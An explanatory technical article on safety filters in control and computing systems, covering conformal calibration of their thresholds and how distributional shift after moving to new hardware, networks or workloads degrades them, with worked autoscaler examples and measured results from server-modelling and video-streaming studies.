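# Safety filters under distributional shift: why a filter tuned in one computing environment can fail in another

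## What is a safety filter, and what changes when it moves to another computing environment?

A safety filter is an automatic check on a proposed action before it is carried out. It allows the action, blocks it, or replaces it with a safer one. Engineers fit such filters to aircraft, robots, cloud servers, operating systems and language models, usually because the component proposing the actions is too complicated to prove safe. Most filters compare a number with a limit, and engineers tend to choose the limit from observations of one system. When the filter is moved to a system with different hardware, software or traffic, the limit can be wrong even though nothing has broken.

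The F-16 fighter has carried this kind of filter since 2014. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a flight in May 2016 on which a student pilot blacked out in a tight turn and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The filter detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. At all other times, the pilot has control.

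### The parts of a filter

A controller is a program that repeatedly observes a system and chooses an action. A common example in cloud computing is the autoscaler, which adds processors to a service when demand rises and removes them when demand falls. The controller whose actions a safety filter checks is called the task policy. Its designers built it for performance, and nobody relies on it for safety. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) divides the filter into a monitor that judges each proposed action, a rule for intervening, and a more cautious fallback policy that takes over when the filter intervenes.

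Suppose an online service has to answer requests within 100 milliseconds (ms), and its autoscaler proposes to cut the number of processors to save money. A model predicts the latency (the delay before an answer) after the cut. The filter adds an error margin to this prediction and permits the cut only if the sum is under 100 ms. If the margin is 15 ms and the model predicts 80 ms, the sum is 95 ms and the filter permits the cut. If the model predicts 90 ms, the sum is 105 ms, so the filter rejects the cut and the fallback keeps the current number of processors.

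The sum is the filter's score and 100 ms is its threshold. Calibration means choosing the threshold, or here the margin, from past observations so that errors stay below a chosen rate. The 15 ms margin might come from a few weeks of records in which actual latency exceeded the prediction by more than that only one time in twenty. Conformal prediction gives such a margin a formal guarantee, provided new data resemble the old. *BACC* (Liu, Farkiani and colleagues, 2026) describes a real autoscaler built along these lines. It forecasts demand, multiplies the forecast by a factor drawn from its own recent errors, and divides the result by the highest load that each copy of the service can tolerate, according to measurements.

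A filter can err in two ways. A false alarm is an intervention on something safe, such as refusing a harmless cut, and it costs money. A miss is a failure to intervene on something unsafe, which here gives customers slow answers. A wider margin reduces misses but increases false alarms. Operators are often very cautious. Liu and colleagues cite an industry report on more than 2,100 organisations whose clusters used, on average, 10% of their processor capacity.

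### Three forms that recur

Some filters, such as those on the F-16 and the autoscaler, override a controller's action. *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) applies the idea to repairs on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services on clusters of servers. A planner, which may be a hand-written program or a language model, proposes one action from a short fixed list, such as rolling back a faulty release. Fixed checks on permissions, resource budgets and disruption then accept or reject it. A cruder kind of filter acts only after the results are in. *SOL* (2022) describes a safeguard on a learned program that borrows processor cores from customers' virtual machines. The safeguard stops the borrowing when performance becomes unacceptable.

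Other filters accept or reject a model's prediction. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, propose them for machine-learned parts of an operating system. In their worked example, the filter guards a model that predicts whether a storage drive will respond slowly, so that the system can send the request to another copy of the data. Once a second, the filter checks how often the model's mistakes have sent requests to a slow drive. If the rate is above 5%, the filter switches the model off and the system returns to its ordinary behaviour. In their demonstration, average delays fell after the switch. They also list checks on single predictions, such as making sure that a model allocating memory never allocates more than the machine has.

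The remaining form classifies behaviour as harmful. A malware detector scores what a program does and quarantines the program if the score exceeds a threshold, while a filter on a language model scores a prompt or a reply and blocks it. These filters have no equation of motion to use, so they learn their scores from labelled examples and treat behaviour as harmful when it resembles the examples that somebody labelled harmful. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) argues for applying the control engineer's filter to dialogue, where it would check what a reply may lead to. In the paper's hypothetical conversation, the filter changes an assistant's advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl before any harm can follow.

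### The ideal filter

Control theory defines exactly what a safety filter should do, starting from the fact that failure can become unavoidable before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no braking or steering can prevent the crash, so a filter that checks only for present failure would act too late.

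The ideal filter allows any action that leaves a safe continuation available, and replaces any other action with one that does. Hsu and colleagues call this filter "perfect" or "least-restrictive". *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy that learns by trial and error behind such a filter, without any knowledge of the filter, can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy. The proof assumes that the perfect filter exists and that the system always responds to actions in the same way. Moving an old filter to a new machine violates the second assumption and probably the first.

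In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues describe a more demanding ideal, a filter that changes the task policy's actions as little as possible over the whole future. Such a filter would need all the policy's later proposals in advance. When they supplied this information in a simulation of a balancing pendulum, the ideal filter intervened only for the first 1.8 seconds, while practical filters kept correcting for about six seconds.

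The tool for deciding whether a safe continuation exists is the safety value function. Let *g*(*x*) be the margin in state *x*: positive while the system is within its limits, negative once it has failed. For the autoscaler, *g* is 100 ms minus the current latency. The value *V*(*x*) is the smallest margin the system will ever have from *x* onwards, if the controller acts as well as possible and disturbances are as bad as possible. It satisfies

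*V*(*x*) = min { *g*(*x*), max over actions *u* of min over disturbances *d* of *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*, *d*)) }

where *f* gives the next state. If *V* is zero or more, failure is still avoidable. If it is negative, the worst disturbances will bring failure whatever the controller does. The ideal filter then has a simple form: work out the worst value that could follow the proposed action, let the action through if that value is at least zero, and otherwise take the action with the best worst case.

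*V* and *g* can differ in sign in a data centre, as they do in front of a wall. New copies of a service may take a minute to start. If latency is 90 ms and demand is about to double within thirty seconds, *g* is still positive at 10 ms, but *V* is already negative because the new copies would start too late. The filter in the autoscaler example is a shortcut, since it checks only the latency after the next cut, not the whole future.

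Nearly every working filter takes some shortcut, because the computation needed to find *V* exactly grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. Beyond that, engineers use a smaller safe region or train a neural network to approximate *V*. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes the usual rule for a filter that uses such a network. The filter keeps the task policy's action if the action's learned score reaches a fixed positive threshold, and otherwise switches to the safe policy. A threshold of zero would be enough if *V* were exact. The threshold is positive to allow for approximation errors (Wabersich and colleagues used 0.02 on their pendulum), and it has to be large enough for the errors that actually occur.

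### What a move can change

Errors of that size depend on where the filter runs. *Transfer Learning for Performance Modeling of Configurable Systems* (Jamshidi, Siegmund and colleagues, 2017) defines a program's environment as its hardware, workload and software version, and reports measurements of 36 environment changes in a logic solver, a video encoder, a database and a compiler. A filter's environment includes slightly more than these three things.

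New hardware rarely speeds everything up equally. Jamshidi and colleagues point out that a faster processor helps a backup feature less than other functions, because the backup mostly reads and writes data. A new software version can also change relative performance on the same machine. Saxena and colleagues warn that updates to an operating system's kernel or drivers can make a model's training data stale. *Linux Kernel Configurations at Scale* (2025) treats a version change as a separate prediction problem, training on Linux 5.4 to predict the size of the compiled kernel in version 5.8. Configuration matters too, and settings interact. Compression speeds up a transfer unless encryption is on, because encrypted data compress poorly. The workload, the stream of requests a system serves, may change in volume, burstiness or kind, as when a database that mostly answered queries starts mostly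 storing new records.

The measuring instruments can also change, as can whatever upstream determines which inputs reach the filter, and both changes are easier to overlook. Liu and colleagues recorded latency at a proxy beside the service, which leaves out the delay between that proxy and the customer. If their threshold were moved to a site that measures latency at the customer's end, it would be applied to larger numbers for the same service. In ARBITER, the operator can replace the hand-written planner with a language model and leave every check as it was. The checks then receive different proposals. That may be harmless for fixed rules about permissions, but an error rate measured on the old planner's proposals may not hold for the new one's.

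### Covariate, label and concept shift

All these changes can produce distributional shift, a difference between the probability distributions of the calibration data and the data the filter receives in use. Statisticians classify this shift by which part of the distribution changes. Here, *x* is the filter's input and *y* is the true value the filter is meant to determine, such as the real latency or whether a program is malicious.

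In covariate shift, the frequency of inputs *x* changes, while the relation of *y* to *x* stays the same. Liu and colleagues' tests of the autoscaler built into Kubernetes are an example, though the threshold there belongs to a controller, not a filter. They tuned the autoscaler's target for processor use on days 11 and 12 of five request records, so that at most 5% of requests in each record failed or were slow. On days 13 and 14, that rate stayed below 1.3% for four records but reached 9.96% for the burstiest. Only the requests had changed, because the tests were run in a simulation where the service responded to a given load by the same rule throughout.

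Label shift is a change in how common each *y* is, without a change in what each class looks like. Suppose a malware detector catches 95% of malicious programs and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half malware, 99% of its alarms are correct. On office computers where one program in a thousand is malicious, 100,000 programs yield 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten is correct. The detector's two error rates are the same, but a threshold that made sense in the laboratory would now overwhelm the people who read the alarms with false ones.

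Concept shift changes the relation between *x* and *y*, so the same *x* now goes with a different *y*. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, deliberately produced this shift with a simulated racing car. Their filter assumed a tyre friction of 1.05, and at a permissive setting it prevented every crash in 60 laps on that surface. They then lowered the friction to 0.6 without updating the filter's assumed value, and the car crashed in 10 of 60 laps. A more conservative setting of the same filter still had no crashes, but it made laps about a second slower on the original surface. The experiment is small and covers one kind of vehicle, but it isolates the effect well because the tracks and the driving policy were the same in both conditions.

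How much of an old model remains useful after a concept shift depends on how much the environment changed. Jamshidi and colleagues found that after small changes, a linear correction (multiplying the old predictions by one constant and adding another) was often enough. After severe changes, only partial knowledge carried over, such as which settings matter most. Later methods reuse old measurements more cleverly, but according to *SNAPPerf* (2026), they still train a new model for each new environment. *SNAPPerf* proposes a pretrained model to avoid this retraining.

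Whether a change is covariate shift or concept shift depends on which inputs the model uses. If the latency model took the type of server as an input, a new type of server would produce an unfamiliar *x*, and a check on inputs could in principle catch it. If the model uses only the number of processors and the request rate, nothing in *x* indicates that the server is new.

The autoscaler in the running example has a model of that narrower sort. Its operators move the service to a new server, and the task policy proposes the same cut under the same traffic. The model again predicts 80 ms, the filter adds 15 ms, and the cut passes at 95 ms. The real latency on this server is 120 ms, 40 ms above the prediction. Nothing has crashed and the logs contain no error messages, but the operators can measure the 120 ms afterwards. If the new server had been faster, the filter would have kept refusing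 safe cuts. Those false alarms would have left no record, because nobody can measure the latency of a cut that never happened.

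## Why does a threshold set on past data stop being valid?

The autoscaler's 15 ms margin failed on the new server because the method used to set it assumes that new errors resemble old ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) presents the standard method, split conformal prediction, and its proof. The proof uses this assumption in only one step, which fails after a move to a different computing environment.

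### Split conformal prediction

The operators fit the latency model to one batch of records and do not change it afterward. They then compute the model's error, the actual latency minus the predicted latency, on each record in a second batch that was not used for fitting. A positive error means the service was slower than predicted. Suppose the second batch has 99 records. The operators sort the errors from smallest to largest and use the 95th, here 15 ms, as the margin.

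In general, with *n* past errors and a tolerated error rate α, the margin is the error at position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, in the sorted list. Here that position is 0.95 × 100 = 95. A 95% margin needs at least 19 past errors, because with fewer the position is beyond the end of the list and the only valid margin is infinite.

In return, the method guarantees that

P(actual latency ≤ predicted latency + margin) ≥ 1 − α.

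This probability is called the coverage. The guarantee holds for any model and any error distribution. A bad model has large errors, so it gets a wide margin. The only condition is that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that the old errors and the new one would be just as probable in any other order. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card affects which ones can follow.

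Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) give a short proof in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. If the new error is ranked together with the 99 old ones, exchangeability makes it equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. It is among the lowest 95 exactly when it does not exceed the margin, which is the 95th smallest of the old errors. Only the claim that all ranks are equally likely depends on exchangeability, and the rest is counting. That claim fails on the new server, where the actual latency was 40 ms above the prediction, so new errors would land near rank 100 almost every time.

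Even when exchangeability holds, the 95% is an average over all the batches of 99 records that the operators might have collected. The true coverage for any one batch varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The 95% is also an average over inputs. Suppose that 90% of the records come from steady traffic, where latency exceeds the margin 3% of the time, and 10% come from bursts, where it does so 23% of the time. The overall rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%, which meets the guarantee, but customers who arrive during a burst get much less protection. A guarantee that held for every input separately would survive any covariate shift, but Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that no method can provide one without further assumptions.

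Exchangeability also fails when a running system stays in the same environment, because each state depends on the one before. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* makes this point about a vehicle's path. Similarly, a service's latency at 2:01 depends on the queue left over from 2:00.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

Suppose bursts grow from 10% of the traffic to 50%, while the server and the software stay the same. Latency then exceeds the margin in 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 23% = 13% of cases, so coverage drops from 95% to 87%. This is a pure covariate shift, since the margin became too small only because the mix of traffic changed.

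However the data shift, coverage can change by at most the total variation distance between the distribution of the calibration data, *P*, and that of the new data, *Q*. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Correia and Louizos (2025) prove this limit in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. For any error *s*, let *h*(*s*) be the probability that a margin from a random calibration batch would cover *s*. Coverage is the average of *h*, taken under *P* for old data and under *Q* for new data. Since *h* always lies between 0 and 1, the two averages cannot differ by more than the total variation distance.

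The bound can be much larger than the actual loss of coverage. In the traffic example, the probability of a burst rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the distance is 0.4. The bound therefore allows coverage to fall to 55%, but coverage actually falls only to 87%. The distance is also hard to measure, and Correia and Louizos call it impractical to estimate from samples when the underlying densities are unknown.

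They propose comparing the two distributions of scores instead, using the area between their cumulative curves, which can be computed from samples. This bounds the loss averaged over all coverage levels, not the loss at 95%. Their version for classifiers needs no labels from the new environment, because the correct class is on a known list and its score must lie between the lowest and highest scores on that list. The resulting bounds can be loose, and a latency model has no such list.

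Another measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses this distance to bound the loss of coverage, and notes that it is often much smaller than the total variation distance. Suppose a new monitoring tool rounds every error to a whole millisecond. The total variation distance is then 1, the maximum, because whole numbers had probability zero before and now have probability one. But rounding moves each error by at most half a millisecond, so the number of errors above 15 ms hardly changes, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is small.

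### Reweighting the old data

If the operators know how the inputs have changed, they can correct the margin. Tibshirani and colleagues weight each old error by the likelihood ratio of its input, which is the input's probability in the new environment divided by its probability in the old one. In the traffic example, the weight is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for an error from a burst and 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for an error from steady traffic, so each burst error counts nine times as much. The new margin is the value below which 95% of the total weight lies. To be safe, this total includes the new case, with its error treated as infinite. The weighted errors then behave like a sample from the new traffic, and the 95% guarantee holds again.

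Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal prediction covered an average of 90.2% of test points when the test data resembled the calibration data. Coverage fell to 82.2% when they resampled the test data to favour certain values of two of the five inputs, and weighting raised it to 90.8%. These conditions were ideal because the researchers had created the shift themselves and knew the exact ratio. In practice, operators have to estimate the ratio from a large number of new inputs, though they do not need the correct answers for those inputs.

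Coverage also varied more from split to split after weighting, because a few heavily weighted points determined most of the result. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². If 10 of the autoscaler's 99 errors come from bursts, the formula gives about 36, so the operators have effectively lost nearly two thirds of their data. Guarantees for one calibration batch can weaken more. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 for one group of inputs and 0.99 for all others. Bounds that scale with the largest ratio are as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, although most of the data have barely shifted, which is the reason for the paper's search for tighter bounds.

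Weighting requires the old data to cover the whole range of new inputs, and a new type of server can violate this. If the latency model takes the server type as an input, the new type has probability zero in the old records, so the ratio is infinite and there are no old errors to give more weight to. If it does not, the move is a concept shift, which weighting cannot repair. Every weight is then 1, so the margin is still 15 ms.

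In principle the method extends to any shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version that uses the joint ratio, for inputs and answers together, but they note that estimating this ratio is feasible mainly for covariate and label shift. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends conformal prediction to every joint distribution of the data, but describes the most general case as "exceedingly impractical to compute". An operator who knew the joint ratio for the new server would already know how latency behaves there and would have little need for the old errors.

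Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, do without the ratio. The operators choose a weight between 0 and 1 for each old record in advance, according to how far they trust it to resemble the present. The loss of coverage is then at most

Σ *w*ᵢ *d*(*Z*, *Z*ⁱ) / (1 + Σ *w*ᵢ)

where *Z* is the sequence of all old records followed by the new one, *Z*ⁱ is the same sequence with the new record and record *i* swapped, and *d* is the total variation distance. For exchangeable data a swap makes no difference, so the bound is zero whatever the weights. For independent records, *d*(*Z*, *Z*ⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of record *i* and the new record, because a swap puts two records out of place.

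Suppose that the operators moved the service some weeks ago, so that 50 of the 99 records come from the old server and 49 from the new one, and that the two distributions are 0.2 apart. With equal weights, the bound on the loss is 2 × 50 × 0.2 / 100, or 20 percentage points. If the operators reduce the weight of each old-server record to 0.1, the bound drops to 2 × 5 × 0.2 / 55, or 3.6 points. Reweighting does not work on the first day after a move, because all 99 records come from the old server. Lowering all their weights shrinks the bound only by widening the margin, which eventually becomes infinite.

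Barber and colleagues also show that only the errors need to stay similar, so a shift in inputs the model doesn't use may not reduce coverage. On records of Australian electricity use, though, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while a weighted version stayed close to the target. Without further assumptions, nobody can predict whether a shift will make coverage too low or too high. The old margin will be too narrow if errors become more variable and too wide if they become less variable.

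### What a shift does to alarms and misses

For a filter that classifies behaviour, the direction of the shift determines which kind of error increases. Suppose the scores of safe inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of unsafe inputs are normally distributed with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 1.645 gives false alarms on 5% of safe inputs and detects 91% of unsafe ones. Now suppose a new environment adds the same amount to every score, as might happen if the system measures its inputs differently. The table shows the results for 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are unsafe.

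| Change in all scores | False alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Unsafe inputs caught | Unsafe inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 91% | 495 | 91 | 9 |
| Up by 1 | 26% | 99% | about 2,570 | 99 | 1 |
| Down by 1 | 0.4% | 64% | 40 | 64 | 36 |

Operators would notice the upward shift within hours, because they would get more than four times as many alarms. The downward shift is harder to notice, because it quadruples the number of misses, and misses do not appear in the alarm log. The filter even seems to improve, since the total number of alarms drops from 586 to 104 and the share of them that are correct rises from 16% to 61%. A filter that raises fewer alarms after a move may therefore be failing, and operators cannot tell from the alarms alone.

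The malware detector's move to the office made most of its alarms false, although both of its error rates stayed the same. A much smaller label shift can have a similar effect. If a fraction *p* of inputs is harmful, the share of alarms that are correct is

*p* × detection rate / (*p* × detection rate + (1 − *p*) × false alarm rate).

If a filter flags 95% of harmful inputs and 1% of safe ones, 49% of the inputs it flags are harmful when one input in 100 is harmful, but only 9% are when one in 1,000 is. The conformal guarantee can still hold in both cases, because a threshold calibrated only on safe examples keeps its false alarm rate whatever the proportion of harmful inputs, as long as the safe inputs look the same. To get back to 49%, the operators would have to cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% without losing any detection. Setting a threshold that strict with the conformal rule takes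 at least 999 safe examples, and a stricter threshold normally misses more harmful inputs.

The threshold also depends on what people counted as unsafe when they labelled the calibration data. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot safety filter that takes a picture of an outcome to avoid and steps in when the robot is heading for a situation too similar to it. In a test with a simulated car, the researchers calibrated the same filter's threshold on three datasets of equal size that differed only in their labels. Two images counted as similar if the car's positions were within 0.3 metres of each other in the first dataset, 0.4 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The car's closest approach to the forbidden position then averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, respectively. The environment was the same each time, so the test does not measure the effect of a move, but it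 does mean that a site with its own definition of failure needs its own threshold, even on identical machines.

Agrawal and colleagues report false positives of 14.5%, 11.1% and 8.2% for the three thresholds in this test. Their figures for precision and recall imply that a "positive" is a state judged safe, so these are unsafe states that the filter missed. The rates are much higher than the 0.5% error level that the team chose for calibration. A conformal guarantee holds only for the quantity that was calibrated. Here that is the similarity between two images, but the filter applies the threshold to a learned prediction of how similar the situation will become later. The guarantee does not extend to this prediction, whose errors Agrawal and colleagues assume are small.

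### Shift that the filter causes itself

The shifts discussed so far have causes outside the filter. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a study of robot navigation, gives traffic density and visibility as typical examples. But a filter changes which actions a system takes, so it also changes which states the system visits and which data it produces. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied this effect in general in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was supposed to predict.

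Suppose the operators collected their 99 errors while the autoscaler ran without a filter. Those records include cuts of every size, including unsafe ones. Once the filter is on with a margin of 15 ms, it blocks every cut with a predicted latency of 85 ms or more. New records therefore contain only mild cuts, on which the model's errors may be small. If the operators recalibrate on these records, the margin might shrink to 8 ms. The filter would then allow cuts with predictions from 85 ms up to 92 ms, which are missing from the new records and on which the model may be least accurate.

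Other people's reactions can also make a threshold invalid. In *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025), a vehicle moves among others that respond to it. Its safety margin is calibrated on data from a controller without one. Adding the margin changes how the vehicle drives, so the others respond differently and the margin no longer fits their behaviour. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes the problem as circular because a new controller produces new data, and recalibrating on that data produces another new controller.

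The simplest remedy is to calibrate again with the finished filter in place. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), which studies cars that adjust their speed to the vehicle ahead, requires the filter to stay fixed throughout calibration. Building the new margin into the filter requires either fresh data or a separate bound on the change. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a bound. It updates the controller in rounds and adds an offset to each threshold, large enough to cover the change in the controller from one round to the next. *Who Moved My Distribution?* looks for a margin that stays valid on the data produced by using it, which is close to what Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability.

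Designers can calculate part of a self-caused shift, unlike one caused by a change of server. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a controller already known to be safe and limits how far a new one may depart from it. Both controllers choose actions with known probabilities, so the likelihood ratio between them can be computed exactly. The method uses the safe controller's data to calibrate a limit on that ratio. According to the paper, recalibration may be necessary if the situations the controller meets also begin to change.

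An experiment by Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems*, suggests that a filter's own caution can take it outside its range. In their simulation, a car had to overtake a vehicle in front while avoiding an oncoming one. The task policy drove straight ahead and crashed or left the road in 46% of trials. They trained five filters, each with a learned safety value and a fallback policy, that differed only in the random starting values of their neural networks. For each filter, they used 10,000 simulated states to measure how far the learned value overestimated what the fallback achieved. They set the margin *q* to a high quantile of these overestimates, and the fallback took over whenever the learned value was *q* or less.

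Violations did not fall steadily as the tolerated error rate was lowered, even though a lower rate gives a larger *q*, which makes the fallback take over earlier. Tabbara and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The first is chance. They ran only 50 trials per setting, so the difference between 4% and 8% is two failures, which could easily be random. The second is distributional shift. During training, the fallback took over only when the car was about to enter an unsafe state. With a large *q*, it took over while the car was still far from the other vehicles, and it could act unpredictably because such states were rare in its training.

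The differences between the five filters are too large to be due to chance alone. At a tolerated error rate of 6%, the filter with the smallest margin (*q* = 0.87) failed in 2% of trials, and the one with the largest (*q* = 2.37) failed in 22%. Failure rates rose with *q* across all five filters. Tabbara and colleagues attribute the 22% failure rate to excessive caution. But *q* measures how much a filter overestimates its own fallback, so a large *q* may just mean that the filter was badly trained. This comparison cannot separate the two explanations, but testing one filter at several values of *q* in many more than 50 trials could. All five filters were still much safer than the task policy on its own.

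Tabbara and colleagues account for the shift that the filter itself causes by adding a second calibration. They fix the complete system, run *N* new trials from random starting states, and count the failures, *k*. The guaranteed probability of a safe trip is (*N* − *k*) / (*N* + 1). A combination of all five filters failed twice in 50 trials, which gives 48/51, or about 94%. This figure includes the effects of the filter's interventions because the trials used the finished filter. It applies only to trips that start and unfold as the trials did, so a change of vehicle or road would require new trials.

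## How much accuracy is lost on new hardware, networks and hosts?

Conformal prediction theory gives upper bounds on how much a shift can reduce coverage, but these bounds are often loose, so the actual loss has to be measured. Such measurements are scarce because they need correct answers from both the old environment and the new one. Three studies report them, for models that predict how Google's servers behave, controllers that stream video over the internet, and classifiers that look for malware on people's computers.

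### A new type of server

Server designers must decide how much memory bandwidth a server needs, or how fast data can move between its processors and memory. *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* (Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google server type, Topaz, that has too little. Its memory traffic stops rising once its processors are about 60% busy. A model that predicts how much bandwidth a mix of jobs will use could prevent such mistakes, but only if it works for servers that don't exist yet.

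Gohil and colleagues collected 1.2 million records from four server types in Google's data centres: Quartz, Jade, Topaz and Opal. Each record describes a server's hardware and the jobs running on it. They trained six kinds of model on three quarters of the records to predict the level of memory traffic that a server exceeds only 10% of the time. They tested the models on the remaining records, and then on Amber, a server type absent from the training data. The table gives the average size of the error as a percentage of the true value.

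| Model | Error on the four familiar types | Error on Amber | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 6.6% | 56% | 8.5 times |
| Gradient boosting | 6.9% | 57% | 8.3 times |
| Bagging | 6.9% | 60.9% | 8.8 times |
| Neural network | 7.0% | 94% | 13.4 times |
| Decision tree | 7.4% | 57.2% | 7.7 times |
| Linear regression | 8.5% | 73.2% | 8.6 times |

The test on familiar servers did not reveal this problem. In that test, the neural network was more accurate than linear regression, but it was much less accurate on Amber. If the autoscaler's latency model lost accuracy at the same rate and the true latency was 80 ms, its average error would grow from less than 6 ms (7%), which fits within the 15 ms margin, to about 45 ms (56%). The study reports the size of the errors but not their direction, so it is unclear whether a filter built on such a model would mostly miss dangers or mostly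 raise false alarms.

These six models' inputs included hardware details such as the server's processor, memory and cache capacities, but none of the models could predict how an unfamiliar server would behave. Gohil and colleagues trace the failure to a shift in the data. Processor use and memory traffic were distributed similarly across the four familiar server types but very differently on Amber.

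New hardware does not always cause such a shift. The team also trained a Bayesian neural network, which produces a spread of predictions instead of a single one, and measured its uncertainty by their standard deviation. Trained on all four familiar types, the network had an average error of 8.7% and an uncertainty of 1.2 gigabytes per second on them. On Amber, the error was 47.7% and the uncertainty was 15.6 gigabytes per second. The team then trained the network again on Quartz and Topaz alone, so Jade and Opal were also new to it.

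| Server type | In the training data? | Error | Uncertainty (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz and Topaz | Yes | 8.0% | 1.0 |
| Jade | No | 12.8% | 1.9 |
| Opal | No | 11.8% | 3.4 |
| Amber | No | 56.0% | 15.0 |

On Jade and Opal, which resembled the training servers, the error was only about one and a half times as large as on familiar hardware, but on Amber it was seven times as large. Adding two more server types to the training data reduced the error on Amber only from 56% to 47.7%.

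Any uncertainty limit between 3.4 and 15 would have accepted the network's predictions for Jade and Opal and rejected those for Amber. That range is wide, but it is based on three unseen server types, only one of which caused a failure. Designers cannot learn from the study where in the range to set the limit, or how often a new generation of servers will resemble Amber rather than Jade. Uncertainty also did not track error closely among the servers that the network handled well, since Opal had higher uncertainty than Jade but lower error.

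A change in workload can do similar damage even when the machines stay the same. In another of the paper's tests, a learned cluster manager kept its rate of performance-target violations near zero at loads like those in its training data, but the rate rose above 22% at three times the largest of those loads.

### From a laboratory network to the internet

In January 2019, Stanford researchers began testing video controllers on the public through Puffer, a website that streams live television in the United States. A streaming service cuts video into chunks, about two seconds long on Puffer, and the controller chooses one of several compression levels for each chunk. Lighter compression gives a better picture but a larger file, and the video stalls if the file arrives too late. The controllers depend on assumptions about the network, much as the autoscaler's filter depends on its latency model,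 although they are not safety filters themselves.

*Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that ran for about eight months of 2019 and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of video. The Puffer website randomly assigned each visit to one of five controllers, and viewers did not know which one they had. BBA, the simplest, chooses the compression level based on how much video the player holds in reserve. Pensieve is a neural network that learned by trial and error in a simulated network. Fugu uses a neural network, trained on Puffer's own traffic, only to predict how long each chunk will take to arrive, and a conventional planning method then chooses the level.

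| Controller | Source of training data | Time stalled | Picture quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Puffer's live traffic | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| BBA | None | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | Simulated network | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |

Pensieve's designers had reported that it beat BBA, both in emulation and on real networks. On Puffer, its picture quality was lower than BBA's, and its small advantage in stalled time was within the margin of error. Distributional shift may not fully explain this result, because Pensieve was designed for a high data rate rather than for Yan and colleagues' measure of picture quality, and it received less information about each chunk than the other controllers.

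A second experiment better isolates the effect of the environment. Yan and colleagues trained another copy of Fugu in an emulator, a laboratory network that replayed recorded broadband speeds with a fixed delay of 40 ms. They included this copy in the random assignment on the live website between January and April 2019. It performed far worse than the Fugu trained on live traffic, and worse than every other controller. The two copies had the same design, so the difference in performance comes from the source of their training data.

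Pensieve improved when the team retrained it on network speeds recorded on Puffer, but it remained clearly worse than BBA and Fugu. A recording of speeds omits much of what happens on a real connection, where delays vary, other traffic competes for capacity, and the speed depends on the size of the video chunk.

Fugu did not, by contrast, get measurably worse with age. Yan and colleagues retrained it every day and compared it with versions last trained between February and May 2019. Across 490,596 streams, they found no benefit from daily retraining, even when the older versions were up to 11 months old. For this service, then, moving from an emulator to the internet did far more harm than going most of a year without retraining. They do not conclude that old versions will always be safe, since a single unfamiliar network might still cause a sudden failure.

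The trial also shows roughly how much data it takes to measure rare failures. Only 4% of streams stalled. Even with at least 2.5 years of video per controller, each controller's 95% confidence interval for stalled time was between ±13% and ±21% of the average. With only a year of video per controller, a 20% improvement would have been too small to detect. Operators comparing two filters' misses face the same difficulty, because misses are usually rare too.

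Later work on the same website showed that training in simulation can succeed. In *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming*, Patel and colleagues (2024) sorted recorded network traces into groups and prioritized the most informative groups during training. In more than a year of testing, covering 59 years of video, their controller became the first on Puffer to improve both picture quality and stalling by a statistically significant amount, reducing stalls by as much as 75%.

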